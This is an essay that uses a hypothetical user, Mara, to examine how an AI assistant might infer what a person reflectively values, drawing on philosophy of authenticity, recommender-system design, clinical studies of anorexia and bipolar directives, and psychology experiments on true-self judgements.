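Mara has an app that plays short clips of novelists talking about their work. After each clip, she has a 50% chance of watching the next one without deciding to, and otherwise she closes the app. She therefore watches two clips per visit on average. If each clip is worth 3 units to her after subtracting the value of her time, a visit is worth 6 units on average.

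The app's designers then make the clips harder to leave but less interesting. The chance of sliding on rises to 90%, so she watches ten clips per visit, and each is now worth only 0.2. Her viewing has risen fivefold, while the value of a visit has dropped from 6 to 2. Opening the app is still worthwhile, so she keeps using it. If the value of a clip fell slightly further, to -0.1, each visit would have a value of -1. If she noticed this, she would have reason to delete the app, and her use would fall from its highest level to zero.

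Viewing would also have risen fivefold if the clips had stayed the same and Mara had opened the app five times as often, perhaps because they were helping with her book. That would have made her better off. An assistant could tell the two cases apart by counting visits separately from clips, provided opening the app is a deliberate choice and sliding into the next clip is not. If she also opens the app out of habit, the number of visits is no better evidence than the number of clips. The calculation also assumes that a clip's value is what Mara would judge it to be on reflection, not how strongly it holds her attention at the time.

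### Watch time and second-order desires

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) argues that most recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what people see next on a platform, rely on data that can't support such distinctions. He takes his account of authenticity partly from Frankfurt: a person is authentic when the desires she acts on match the second-order desires she reflectively endorses. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate those second-order desires by design, because they learn mainly from clicks, likes, comments and viewing time.

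He imagines scrolling past one video and staying on another for twelve seconds. He may like such videos and want more of them. The video may only have caught his eye, in which case he may have no preference between the two, prefer the one he skipped, or think both a waste of time. He may have watched it because he hated it. Or he may not have been watching at all, because his wife had started talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases, and is likely to show him more videos like it.

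The example supports a broader conclusion than Brown draws. Viewing time does not show whether the man enjoyed the video or even watched it, and neither question is about second-order desires, so viewing time is poor evidence about desires of any order. More behaviour would help with some of the cases. If he watched similar videos to the end every day for a month, he was probably not talking to his wife. But this would not show whether he wished he could stop, which is where Brown's argument is strongest.

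Brown recognises that recommenders don't rely on behaviour alone. He uses a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, which adds the probability that a post is liked, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share, and a term for expected viewing time. It then subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait. People do click on clickbait, so the designers must have decided for themselves that it deserves a penalty.

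Some behaviour is also more informative than a click. Brown reports an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phones that they could not easily override. 78% set binding limits without being paid to, and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is good evidence that many people, when planning ahead, want to use their phones less than they otherwise would. It doesn't show that they have a second-order desire, since someone may set a limit only because she wants to sleep.

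Brown's main remedy is to ask people what they want to see, through surveys, a choice of feeds, or a recommender they can talk to. He acknowledges that many users ignore the controls platforms already offer, but thinks improved controls might work better. He also sees a drawback in giving people exactly what they ask for. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists she might never have requested.

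Mara's ten hours are ambiguous, like the twelve seconds. She may love those evenings, be unable to refuse, or be avoiding a chapter. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about the opposite choice. Putting a career before relationships looks the same whether the person is ambitious or under social pressure.

### Asking people to reflect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a conversation can do better. They used a language model both to question people about their values and to predict their later judgements. First, the person comments on a varied set of examples. The model then guesses which features she is relying on, suggests others she might consider, and asks why each does or doesn't matter to her. If this changes her mind, she can revise her comments. Finally, the model asks about the example for which its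 prediction is least certain, and uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new cases.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether a software agent gathering apples in a shared orchard was behaving "respectfully". After the reflective conversation, each person labelled 50 scenarios. The model predicted these labels with a balanced accuracy of 68%, against 59% for a version that saw the person's comments on examples but had no such conversation. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when someone was bound to be hurt. Accuracy was 65% with the conversation and 53% without it, but with so few people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

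Labels alone sometimes worked better than conversation. Blair and colleagues also trained a small neural network for each person on 30 of that person's labels. It reached only 59% in the orchard but 79% in the driving study, well above the conversational model, which had used six examples. Conversation therefore seems most useful when people differ widely and the helper has few examples to learn from.

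The more important finding for Mara's assistant came from interviews, in which several people in the orchard study said that the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be. But everyone labelled the scenarios only after the conversation, so the scores measure how well the model predicted views it had helped to form. Researchers could test whether the conversation revealed people's views or changed them by also collecting labels beforehand, or by giving different people different suggestions and checking whether their views diverged.

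Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue with an AI system, it is hard to tell what the user would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted. If Mara's assistant asks, "Does discipline matter to you here?", she may say yes because it does, or because the question made it sound important. The assistant would learn more by first asking what she pays attention to when she decides how to spend an evening, and suggesting answers only once she has run out of her own.

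### What each kind of data shows about Mara

Suppose the assistant now has all these kinds of evidence. Her calendar shows 10 hours with friends. The invitations she accepts a week ahead would add up to about 5. She says 9 when asked on a calm afternoon, and 8 after a long conversation with the assistant. The assistant's estimates from extrapolating her views range from 4.5 to 12.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
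|---|---|---|
| Calendar | What she does, and when the pattern changes | Whether she would endorse the pattern |
| Plans and limits she sets ahead | That she wants different things at different times | Which time should have authority |
| Her answer on a calm afternoon | What she is willing to affirm when asked | Whether the answer comes from her own judgement or from what others expect |
| Reflective conversation | Which reasons she gives, and whether they survive examples | How much the questions shaped the answer |
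| Extrapolation | What many ways of reflecting agree on | A single number of hours |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things. The gap between 5 and 10 is useful because it shows that Mara plans quieter weeks than she has. The assistant can point this out and ask whether she more often regrets the evenings she went out after planning to write or the evenings she stayed in. Her answer, which the calendar doesn't record, would help to show whether her plans or her decisions on the day deserve more trust.

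The assistant should ask this before it changes Mara's calendar, because its changes could affect what she later says she endorses. It does not have to settle the exact number first. It can already rule out 0 and 15, which none of the evidence supports, and tell Mara about her friend's move before asking her to choose among the remaining options.

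## First check: whether the reflecting part is one faction among others

Suppose Mara's assistant has told her about her friend's move, waited for a calm afternoon and asked open questions. Her answer may still be unreliable, because the part of her that reflects may be a faction, meaning a part with a stake in the conflict it judges. It may be driven by her wish to look good in front of the writers' group, to keep control of impulses that once embarrassed her, or to obey her parents' rule about idle evenings.

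The objection to reflective endorsement is that the test treats what Mara says on reflection as decisive, even though the reflecting part of her has aims that the outcome affects. That part also controls what she says about herself, so the assistant learns about her other parts mainly from what she does.

Even if the assistant escaped the circle described earlier and knew for certain that the watcher does Mara's reflecting, the watcher could still be biased.

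Suppose the assistant thinks the reflecting part is equally likely to be impartial or an ally of the book. Suppose also that an impartial part would favour the book in half of such conflicts, and an ally in all of them. The probability that the reflecting part is an ally then rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if Mara decides for the book, and falls to zero if she decides for her friends. A real ally would sometimes favour her friends, so the probability would fall to something low rather than zero. But if the assistant asks whether the reflecting part should decide, the answer would not be informative, because both kinds would say yes and the probability would stay at 1/2.

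The assistant therefore learns most from verdicts that go against the interest it suspects of shaping them. When calm, Mara said that about 9 hours should go to friends and 6 to the book, which would be surprising if the watcher controlled everything she said.

### Doubts about the higher level

Irving Thalberg raised an early version of the objection in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978). He asked why we should assume that a person's second-order attitudes are more truly hers than the desires they are about. Watson had complained that higher-order desires have no special authority. Thalberg's question suggests that they may even have less authority than first-order desires, since a person's second thoughts can be more timid or conventional than her first ones.

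In *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986), Marilyn Friedman connects this doubt with upbringing. She considers a woman who grew up believing that a woman's place is in the home. On reflection, she endorses this ideal and disapproves of her wish for a different life, but she is frustrated and unhappy. A theory that privileges the higher level implies that she would govern herself better if she made her wishes fit the ideal. Friedman thinks the woman may learn more about what matters to her from her frustration than from the ideal. She wants people to be able to criticise their principles in light of their desires, as well as the other way round.

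Mara's reluctance to leave a party could likewise be a reason to question her ideal of discipline. Frustration alone doesn't prove that the ideal is wrong, since people giving up smoking are frustrated too, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask her about the ideal again.

The best-known example of reflection going wrong is Huckleberry Finn's judgement that he ought to turn Jim in. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck learned this judgement from his town, while the sympathy that stops him is a response to what he has seen of Jim, even though he never deliberates about it.

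Arpaly's case of Emily is closer to Mara's. Emily has always judged that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. She becomes restless and sad on the programme and leaves because of these feelings, though she considers them a poor reason. The programme suits her badly, and her feelings are responding to signs of this that she has not put together. Arpaly argues that Emily acts more rationally by leaving than she would have by following her judgement.

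These examples show that an unendorsed motive can be wiser than a considered judgement. But Arpaly stipulates that the programme is wrong for Emily, whereas a real helper would see only a student who says she wants to stay and seems miserable. Our verdict on Huck depends on our moral views. His sympathy is better than his judgement because slavery is wrong, but that doesn't make the sympathy more truly *his*.

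### Theories that leave reflection out

One response is to stop treating reflection as special, as Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder do in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). They hold that a person deserves more praise or blame for an act when the beliefs and desires behind it are well integrated into her personality, meaning they are deep and do not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. She need not endorse them. Huck can therefore deserve credit for protecting Jim even while he condemns himself for it.

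Chandra Sripada's *Self-Expression* (2016) identifies a person's deep self with what she cares about. Caring about something involves a pattern of motives, feelings and judgements. Someone who cares about a friend will go out of her way for him, worry when he is ill, and treat his needs as reasons to act. On Sripada's view, cares can conflict and still all belong to the deep self.

As with the test of stability, Mara's friendships and her book would both qualify under either theory, and the watcher's ideal of discipline probably would not. The watcher would then lose its special position, but the assistant would still have no way to divide the 15 hours between two things Mara really cares about. Arpaly, Schroeder and Sripada were trying to explain responsibility, and for that it may be enough to know that an act expresses something deep in the person.

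These theories have a clear advantage when applied to people who find it hard to examine their own minds. Stout (2018) argues in *Autism, Metacognition, and the Deep Self* that the deep self does not require metacognition, the ability to reflect on one's own mental states. He cites research that finds striking impairments of this ability in autistic people, and argues that theories which require it can't satisfactorily explain their responsibility. This generalisation about autistic people is too broad, since many autistic adults describe themselves with great insight. But Stout's argument still has force as long as some people can care deeply about things without being able to reflect on their desires.

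Suppose a young man cannot say which of his desires he would like to be moved by, but he spends every Saturday at a railway museum and is distressed when it closes for repairs. His lack of a second-order volition gives a helper no reason to ignore the museum. Similarly, if Mara can defend discipline fluently but can only say of her friends that she likes being with them, a test that relies on what she says will favour discipline because she can defend it better, regardless of how much it matters to her.

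### A sincere speaker with hidden motives

The reflecting part might also be sincere and still serve a different part. Wei Dai (2009), in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, builds a simple agent of this kind to test proposals for extracting a person's true preferences. The agent has an unconscious part, the "master", which values health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part, the "slave", which controls everything the agent does and says. The master influences the slave through pleasure and pain, and by changing what the slave values for its own sake. The slave normally knows nothing about this.

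Dai's example is a number theorist who sincerely says he loves mathematics for its own sake. He loves it because the unconscious part gave him that interest as a route to status. He suddenly finds mathematics pointless and turns to politics and philanthropy, without knowing that the unconscious part has found a better route to status. The model would also explain why people who sincerely want power for altruistic reasons often lose their altruism once they have it.

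Dai asks whose preferences a helper should extract from this agent, and considers three answers. If the helper treats the agent as a whole, the unconscious part's values look like the real ones and mathematics looks like a means to them. The helper could instead count only the conscious part, perhaps because only conscious beings matter morally, but then the answer would depend on whether the helper asked before or after the change of interest. The third answer is a compromise between the two parts, which Dai associates with the economist Robin Hanson while admitting to not understanding the rationale.

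One commenter objected that a part that seeks status would be unlikely to choose mathematics, and that odd human obsessions are more plausibly misfirings of a general tendency to pursue whatever a society encourages. Another said that if he were the conscious part, he would go by its preferences and count the unconscious part's only as far as the conscious part cared about them. His reply illustrates the faction objection, since the conscious part would naturally favor its own preferences.

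A third reader asked what the conscious part would say if it learned about the unconscious one. Dai did not know, but this is the most useful question in the exchange for a helper. Mara's assistant could tell her that she tends to praise discipline just after her group has met, and ask whether this changes her mind. She might decide that she wanted the group's respect more than the extra writing time, or she might say that she wants the book anyway. An interest that began as a bid for status can become something a person values for itself, so a discreditable origin is not enough to disqualify it.

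### Anorexia and the question of whose wish it is

Clinicians who treat anorexia nervosa have to decide whether a patient's refusal of food or treatment expresses her own wishes. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of respondents agreed that refusal is due to the illness and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality.

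Tony Hope, Jacinta Tan and two colleagues interviewed 29 women being treated for anorexia at clinics in the south of England. According to the Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011), the researchers asked about the illness, compulsory treatment and decision-making. They did not ask about authenticity, but almost all the women brought it up. Many saw the anorexia as separate from their real selves, and some described a struggle for power between the two.

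For *Externalizing your eating disorder* (2021), Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues interviewed 14 young women at a Dutch treatment centre. Some experienced anorexia as alien, some as one side of themselves, and some as so entangled with them that they could not imagine who they would be without it. Their views often shifted during the illness. One woman said she at first thought "I am my eating disorder", which gradually became "I have an eating disorder" as she improved. The women's weight and the time since their diagnosis did not predict which view they held, although only a very strong pattern would show up in a sample of 14.

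At its worst, anorexia can take over the standpoint from which a patient reflects. Young people in *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me* recalled sharing the illness's goals at the time and cutting off friends and interests to pursue them. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They found changes in what the patients valued as well as difficulties in thinking, and concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways that traditional legal approaches miss. *The ability to value* points out that such patients often pass clinical tests of capacity, the ability to make a particular decision. But a clinician who judges a patient incapable because the patient values thinness too highly is no longer neutral about which values are correct.

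Attributing every unwelcome wish to the illness is just as bad. One woman told Voswinkel and her colleagues that her parents blamed the eating disorder for anything she said that they didn't like, including things she genuinely wanted. If a helper reasons like this, nothing the patient says can count against the helper's view of her.

Asking the patient after she recovers doesn't settle the matter, because she is then judging a conflict that her side has won. Three of the women in *How and why does the disease progress?* who had identified with the illness formed a different identity as they recovered. But treatment may have taught patients what to say, since family-based treatment trains them and their parents to regard the illness as something separate. The interviews can't show whether patients discovered something about the illness or learned a way of speaking in therapy.

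We still have a reason to prefer the recovered standpoint, because reflection deserves more trust when it leaves room for a person's other concerns than when it excludes them. A woman who has recovered can usually remember what restriction did for her, and she also cares about her friends, her studies and her health. While she was ill, she may have been unable to see why any of these mattered.

Hope and his colleagues deny that having an inauthentic wish is the same as lacking capacity, or that inauthenticity by itself justifies overriding a refusal. But they don't think clinicians should simply accept the refusal. They recommend tracking the patient's views over time, and suggest that a persistent inner conflict may indicate a lack of capacity. In that case, they think, the evidence might perhaps justify treating her against her will.

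### Instructions that bind a person when she is ill

In bipolar disorder, severe episodes come and go, so a person can plan for them while she is well. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes documents in which people consent in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and which they cannot revoke during the crisis they planned for. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives.

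*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents who reported a clinical diagnosis, 77% thought it was definitely or probably a good idea for a person's advance plan to apply even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave.

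| View of self-binding directives | Respondents who gave usable reasons | Most common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Thinking becomes distorted during illness (89% of this group) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems in writing or applying the directive (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems (51%); thinking during illness is valid (40%); overriding it is disrespectful or violates rights (40%) |

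The reasons respondents gave are more informative than these percentages, which may overstate support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers, and respondents read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea.

If most respondents were well when they answered, the survey could also look like a vote by one faction, their well selves, to overrule their ill selves. One respondent said that during episodes she is convinced her suicidal wishes are her true desires. Afterwards she is grateful that she didn't act on them, and she would be mortified if anyone overruled her advance plans. She might have answered differently if the researchers had asked her during an episode.

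But these respondents had reasons beyond a preference for one side of themselves. Many had lived through both conditions, often several times, and 62% had been in hospital. Their main argument was that severe illness damages their ability to make decisions. Other people can at least partly check this without deciding which condition is the true self. A clinician can find out whether someone understands what a drug is for and whether they can compare the likely results of taking and refusing it. Gergel and her colleagues note that most respondents seemed to assume that a directive should take effect only once this ability was impaired.

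The people who disagreed had serious reasons. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and thought severe depression did the real damage. She expected a psychiatrist to press her to accept treatment for both. Another feared what might happen because her family was very controlling. Their answers suggest a directive should specify which states it covers, and someone should check whose wishes went into it. People who had been detained for treatment did not reject the idea more often. Of those in favour, 36% had been detained, compared with 25% of those opposed, a gap that could be due to chance.

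Suppose Mara told her assistant in January to decline every weekday invitation until June, whatever she said later. She might call this a self-binding directive. But when she changes her mind in March, she is as able to weigh the book against her friends as she was in January. The assistant could reasonably ask her to wait a day before dropping the plan, because she made it for a reason. It should not hold her to the plan as it might if an illness had impaired her judgment.

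### Two replies on behalf of reflection

Defenders of reflective endorsement can reply that the objection misdescribes how someone makes up her mind, because the person herself endorses a desire, not a part of her. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that when we deliberate, we have to think of ourselves as something over and above our desires that chooses among them. From Mara's point of view, it would be absurd to treat her conclusion as one more desire to weigh against the others.

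This is a good reply to anyone who takes the parts literally. But Mara herself has reached several different conclusions, some of them influenced by a wish for approval or a fear of being lazy, and the assistant can't use the reply to decide which to follow. She also goes to parties herself, so by the same reasoning her friendships are just as much hers.

The other reply is that every test has to privilege something. Arpaly and Schroeder privilege depth and integration, Sripada privileges cares, and a compromise between the parts privileges whatever determines their bargaining power. The first of these tests would count a deep, lifelong and well-integrated prejudice as part of a person's true self. By reflecting, people can at least notice mistakes in their earlier reflection, which they cannot do by feeling alone. Emily, for example, could examine why she is miserable and change her judgement.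 The critics rely on reflection too, since readers who side with Huck's sympathy have thought about it and approve of it.

The assistant can accept most of this. It needs some standard, and what Mara thinks after reflection is more useful than her strongest urge. But one side of her may control what she concludes, more in some cases than in others. We let judges decide cases even though they have interests, but we ask them to step aside when they have a stake in the case. Similarly, the assistant can keep reflective endorsement as its test and look for evidence that one side has controlled a particular result.

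### Signs of a faction

| Sign | How the assistant could check | Why the sign may be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes with mood or audience | Ask on several days, and compare what she tells different people | A mood or a friend may remind her of something relevant |
| Other wishes never get a hearing | Ask her to make the best case for the side she rejects | She may have considered that side long ago |
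| The reasons are borrowed | Ask why the reason matters to her, and whether she would apply it to a friend | People learn many good reasons from others |
| The verdict always favours the same side | Ask about weeks in which the other side has an unusually strong claim | One side may really matter more |

None of these signs is decisive. Therapists worry that a part can pass for the Self, so a gentle tone can easily mislead. Several signs together are better evidence, but only if the assistant looks for them in every verdict, not just the ones it dislikes.

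Suppose that over six months Mara says or writes 40 times that she wants to be someone who works. Her group meets every second Tuesday. The two days after each meeting make up a seventh of all days, so if the meetings made no difference, about 6 of the 40 remarks would fall on those days. The assistant finds that 26 did. She addressed most of these to members of the group and none to her oldest friend.

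The assistant then asks her to make the best case for an evening out. She begins by calling it a lack of willpower, which isn't an argument for going out. When the assistant asks why working every evening matters, she says people who go out during the week never finish anything. She first heard this from another member of the group, she wouldn't say it to a friend who was writing a book, and she can name several novelists who were always at parties. The remark shows every sign on the list except perhaps the last, which is hard to judge from a single slogan.

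Her calmer judgement does better. When the assistant asked her on six days how she would divide the 15 hours, she gave her friends between 8 and 10. She could explain what she would lose by giving more time to either the book or her friends, and her reasons were specific to that book and those people. Still, she might be giving these answers because part of her dislikes conflict and finds compromise soothing.

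To find out, the assistant can ask about weeks when an even-handed answer would make little sense. If Mara would give 13 hours to friends in the week before her oldest friend moves abroad, and 2 in the week before a chapter is due, she is responding to what is at stake. If she says 9 and 6 for both weeks, she may only be repeating a formula, and the assistant should ask her to consider each week separately.

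The assistant should then stop treating "I want to be someone who works" as having authority over her other wishes. The wish to write still counts, but as one wish among the others. She judges that the book is worth about 6 hours a week, one more than it gets now.

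## Second check: whether the observer's morality decided the answer

Mara's assistant now plans to discount her slogan about work and follow her calmer judgement, which gives about 9 hours to friends and 6 to the book. Many people who have never met her would recommend much the same. If the assistant also thinks a good life includes plenty of friendship, it may have trusted the answer it liked and looked for faults in the other. It checked whether one side of Mara had controlled her answers, but its own values could have affected how it read each sign.

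Psychologists have good evidence that people make this kind of mistake about one another. People tend to count whatever they themselves think is good as part of someone else's true self.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

For *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies. In the first, 130 people read short stories about someone who had changed, such as a heavy drinker who became sober or a sober person who started drinking heavily. Participants were more likely to say a change came from the person's true self, "the deepest, most essential aspect of his being", when it was for the better.

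The second study tested whether observers' own moral values affected what they saw as the true self. Its 201 participants read about changes that liberals would welcome, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and changes that conservatives would welcome, such as an atheist becoming religious. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self emerging in the changes they approved of.

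In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. They report each effect size as a partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor explains, after setting aside the variation that the experiment's other factors explain.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
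|---|---|---|
| Study 1: moral direction of the change, when people chose between true self and surface self | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Study 1: moral direction of the change, on a nine-point scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Study 2: match between the change and the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first study's effects shrank, as Lee and Feldman had expected, but remained large. The effect of politics became much larger, perhaps because participants could now call themselves independent, whereas everyone in the original study had to choose between liberal and conservative. On the nine-point scale, liberals rated liberal changes 6.1 on average and conservative changes 4.9. Conservatives rated them 5.6 and 6.6, respectively.

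People often departed from these tendencies. Participants in the replication attributed 68% of the good changes to the true self, but also 54% of the bad ones. In the story about a boss, more of them chose the true self when the boss changed for the worse. The story about alcohol fits the pattern much better. About 65% attributed recovery to the true self, and only 35% attributed the slide into alcoholism to it.

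In both studies, participants knew very little about what the person in the story thought of the change. They may have assumed that most people would approve of becoming sober, and so inferred that sobriety was closer to the true self. The third study rules out this explanation because it specified what the person thought on reflection.

*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes a study that asked participants whether a man's belief about homosexuality was part of his true self when it conflicted with his feelings. In one version, he has a strong desire to sleep with other men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. In the other, he feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. Anyone who identifies the true self with reflection should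 count the belief as part of it in both versions, and anyone who identifies it with feeling should do so in neither. Instead, liberals tended to count the accepting belief but not the condemning one, and conservatives did the reverse.

Of the three studies, this one is most like the problem a helper faces, because it describes a conflict between what someone wants and what he thinks he should want. Lee and Feldman did not try to replicate it, partly because it involves religion, which they consider a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States. It therefore has less support than the other two.

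### Wanting to become a bad person

Frankfurt's theory and the tendency to see the true self as good usually lead to the same verdict, since people mostly endorse what is good in them and reject what is bad. To separate the two, researchers need a character who wants to become worse. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019) created such a character for the last of six studies on how people see drug users.

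The analysis included 636 participants, who read about Jim, whose character changes after he takes a drug. In the four versions of the story, Jim became either a good person or a bad one, and beforehand he had wanted either that change or the opposite one. Every version called the drug a medication so that disapproval of illegal drugs would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how far Jim had moved from his true self, with higher numbers meaning farther away.

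| Comparison | Average distance from true self | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Became good, or became bad | 55 and 81 | 0.21 |
| Had wanted the change, or had not | 59 and 74 | 0.07 |

Participants thought Jim was closer to his true self when he had wanted the change, as Frankfurt's theory would suggest, but whether he became good or bad accounted for three times as much of the variation in their answers. The theories make different predictions for the case where Jim wanted to become bad and did. Participants put him much farther from his true self in that case than when he wanted to become good and did.

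"Three times as much" can exaggerate the contrast. The moral direction of the change moved the average by 26 points and Jim's endorsement moved it by 14, so the first difference is less than twice the second. Partial eta squared enlarges the contrast because it depends on the squares of such differences.

The result also comes from a single question that Earp and colleagues treated as exploratory. Their main measure combined four questions about how much Jim had changed as a person. On that measure, the direction of the change and Jim's endorsement of it each had only a small effect (partial eta squared of 0.01). Participants thought Jim had changed more when he became bad than when he became good (83 points out of 100, against 77), but only if he had not wanted the change.

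A defender of Frankfurt could also object that Jim's attitude was a poor example of reflective endorsement. Jim wanted to be a "bad boy" before he took the drug, and may not have thought much about what that would be like. The study shows that people give some weight to what a person wants to become, and also to their own view of whether he should become it. It didn't measure how much weight they would give to a wish he still had after careful thought.

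### Three versions of Sandra

Joshua Knobe, who worked on the 2014 studies, draws a stronger conclusion in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, a December 2024 blog post. He argues that philosophers have misunderstood why their favourite example is convincing. He compares three versions of a woman called Sandra.

In the first case, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most readers think the craving is not part of her true self, as they do with Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In the second, she has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends use heroin and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, yet readers tend to regard the aversion as part of her true self. Knobe concludes that readers excluded the craving because it was for heroin, and that Sandra's rejection of it had no effect on their verdict.

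Knobe therefore thinks we should test the role of reflection with desires that seem neither good nor bad. In his third version, Sandra is a student choosing between subjects A and B. She strongly wants to study A and sometimes stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that studying A would be a mistake and that she should study B. Knobe says most people faced with cases like this think the desire for A is closer to her true self.

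He cites no data for this claim. The nearest results are in *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, which reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults on whether people's authentic preferences come from their "gut" or their "head". Its supplemental online materials give a detailed breakdown for the first experiment, which included four neutral choices, such as whether to have a coffee, and four in which one option was bad, such as whether to take a drug or steal a sandwich.

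| Type of choice | Gut reveals the authentic preference | Head reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.5% | 42.5% |
| Gut favours the bad option | 14.6% | 51.2% |
| Head favours the bad option | 45.9% | 14.7% |

(In the last two rows, most of the remaining participants said that the authentic preference was whatever was right.)

In the neutral cases, participants favoured the gut by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. The margin was largest for buying a coffee, where 60% chose the gut, and absent for changing suppliers, where 48% did. *Deciding to be authentic*, which reports five further experiments, also finds that people associate authenticity with intuitive choice. This evidence gives Knobe's claim about neutral cases some support, but does not show that most people side with the unreflective desire in general.

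These experiments also don't test second-order desires directly. Someone can crave a coffee and think she shouldn't have one without wishing that she didn't want it. The student in Knobe's example makes the comparison harder because she reads about A late at night, which suggests that she cares about it and isn't merely having an urge. A fairer test would include versions in which she stays up reading about B.

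His second Sandra has a similar problem. She wants to lose her aversion to heroin so that her friends will accept her, which is not a reason to value heroin itself. A defender of reflective endorsement could say that she wants to have the desire for heroin but does not really endorse acting on it. To avoid this complication, we could suppose that Sandra has thought for months about what heroin would do to her and still believes that her life would be better with it. Many readers would probably still side with her aversion, but researchers would have to test this.

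Knobe is right that the heroin example mixes two explanations. But he goes too far in saying that Sandra's own rejection of the desire plays no part, because Jim's endorsement affected people's judgements in the study by Earp and colleagues.

### What these judgements can and cannot show

These experiments record what people believe about the true self, mostly someone else's. Such beliefs do not settle which part of a person has authority, and neither do the opinions of Mara's editor and her oldest friend.

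The experiments weaken one argument for reflective endorsement. Readers who meet the unwilling addict usually agree that his desire to refrain is more truly his own, and philosophers have often used this agreement to support theories of identification. But readers might agree simply because they think taking drugs is bad. A theory based on endorsement needs support from cases where the endorsed desire is neutral or bad, or from an argument that does not rely on such reactions. Watson, in his account of values, and Bratman, in his account of policies, both give such arguments, so the experiments weaken their accounts less than a theory that relies mainly on the addict case.

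A helper could accept the pattern and hold that the true self is whatever draws a person towards the good. This view is coherent, but she would have to decide what is good before she could find anyone's true self. She would then be acting on her own moral judgement and attributing it to the person she was helping.

Asking what Mara values, instead of what her true self is, doesn't avoid the problem. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe describe an earlier experiment about another man called Jim. In one version, he believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination, and in the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels a pull towards equality. In both, he acts on the pull and wishes he could be rid of it. People tended to deny that the first Jim valued discrimination but to say that the second Jim valued equality. Newman and colleagues also discuss research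 on weakness of will, which found that people are less inclined to see weakness when someone gives in to a desire they consider good. Mara's editor might therefore call her evenings out a weakness, while her oldest friend might call them a sign of what she really values.

Observers may not notice that their own morality is influencing their answer. In a supplementary study for *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, 200 people said what would reveal a person's authentic preference in a moral decision, considered in the abstract. Only 11.5% chose "whatever is good or right", and 56% chose the gut. Yet when people judged particular cases, their answers shifted between gut and head depending on which favoured the better option. So Mara's assistant can't rule out the bias just by asking itself whether it has been impartial. An AI system that learned from human writing may well have picked up the same bias.

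### Swapping which desire is the good one

The helper can use a control based on the two stories about Jim and race. She writes down the facts that led to her verdict, such as which desire the person endorses, for how long, and for what reasons. She then swaps the moral value of the two desires, keeps everything else the same, and judges the case again.

Suppose that in the original case the person endorses the desire the helper thinks is good, and in the swapped case the person endorses the desire the helper thinks is bad.

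| Desire she calls real in the original | Desire she calls real after the swap | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | Endorsed | The person's endorsement |
| Endorsed | Unendorsed | The helper's morality |
| Unendorsed | Unendorsed | A preference for spontaneous desires |
| Unendorsed | Endorsed | Some other difference between the cases, or chance |

The original verdict is consistent with both of the first two rows, so the helper cannot use it to tell them apart. This is the difficulty with the unwilling addict. A single pair may mislead, so the helper should try several.

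Mara's assistant suspects that it favours friendship, so it should construct a case in which the same kinds of evidence support the book. Suppose Mara belongs to a volunteers' group and often says, "I want to be someone who is there for people." She says it mostly in the two days after the group meets, never says it to her editor, and gives reasons borrowed from other members. But on six calm days she gives the book 8 to 10 of her 15 hours, and she can explain what she would lose by giving more time to either side.

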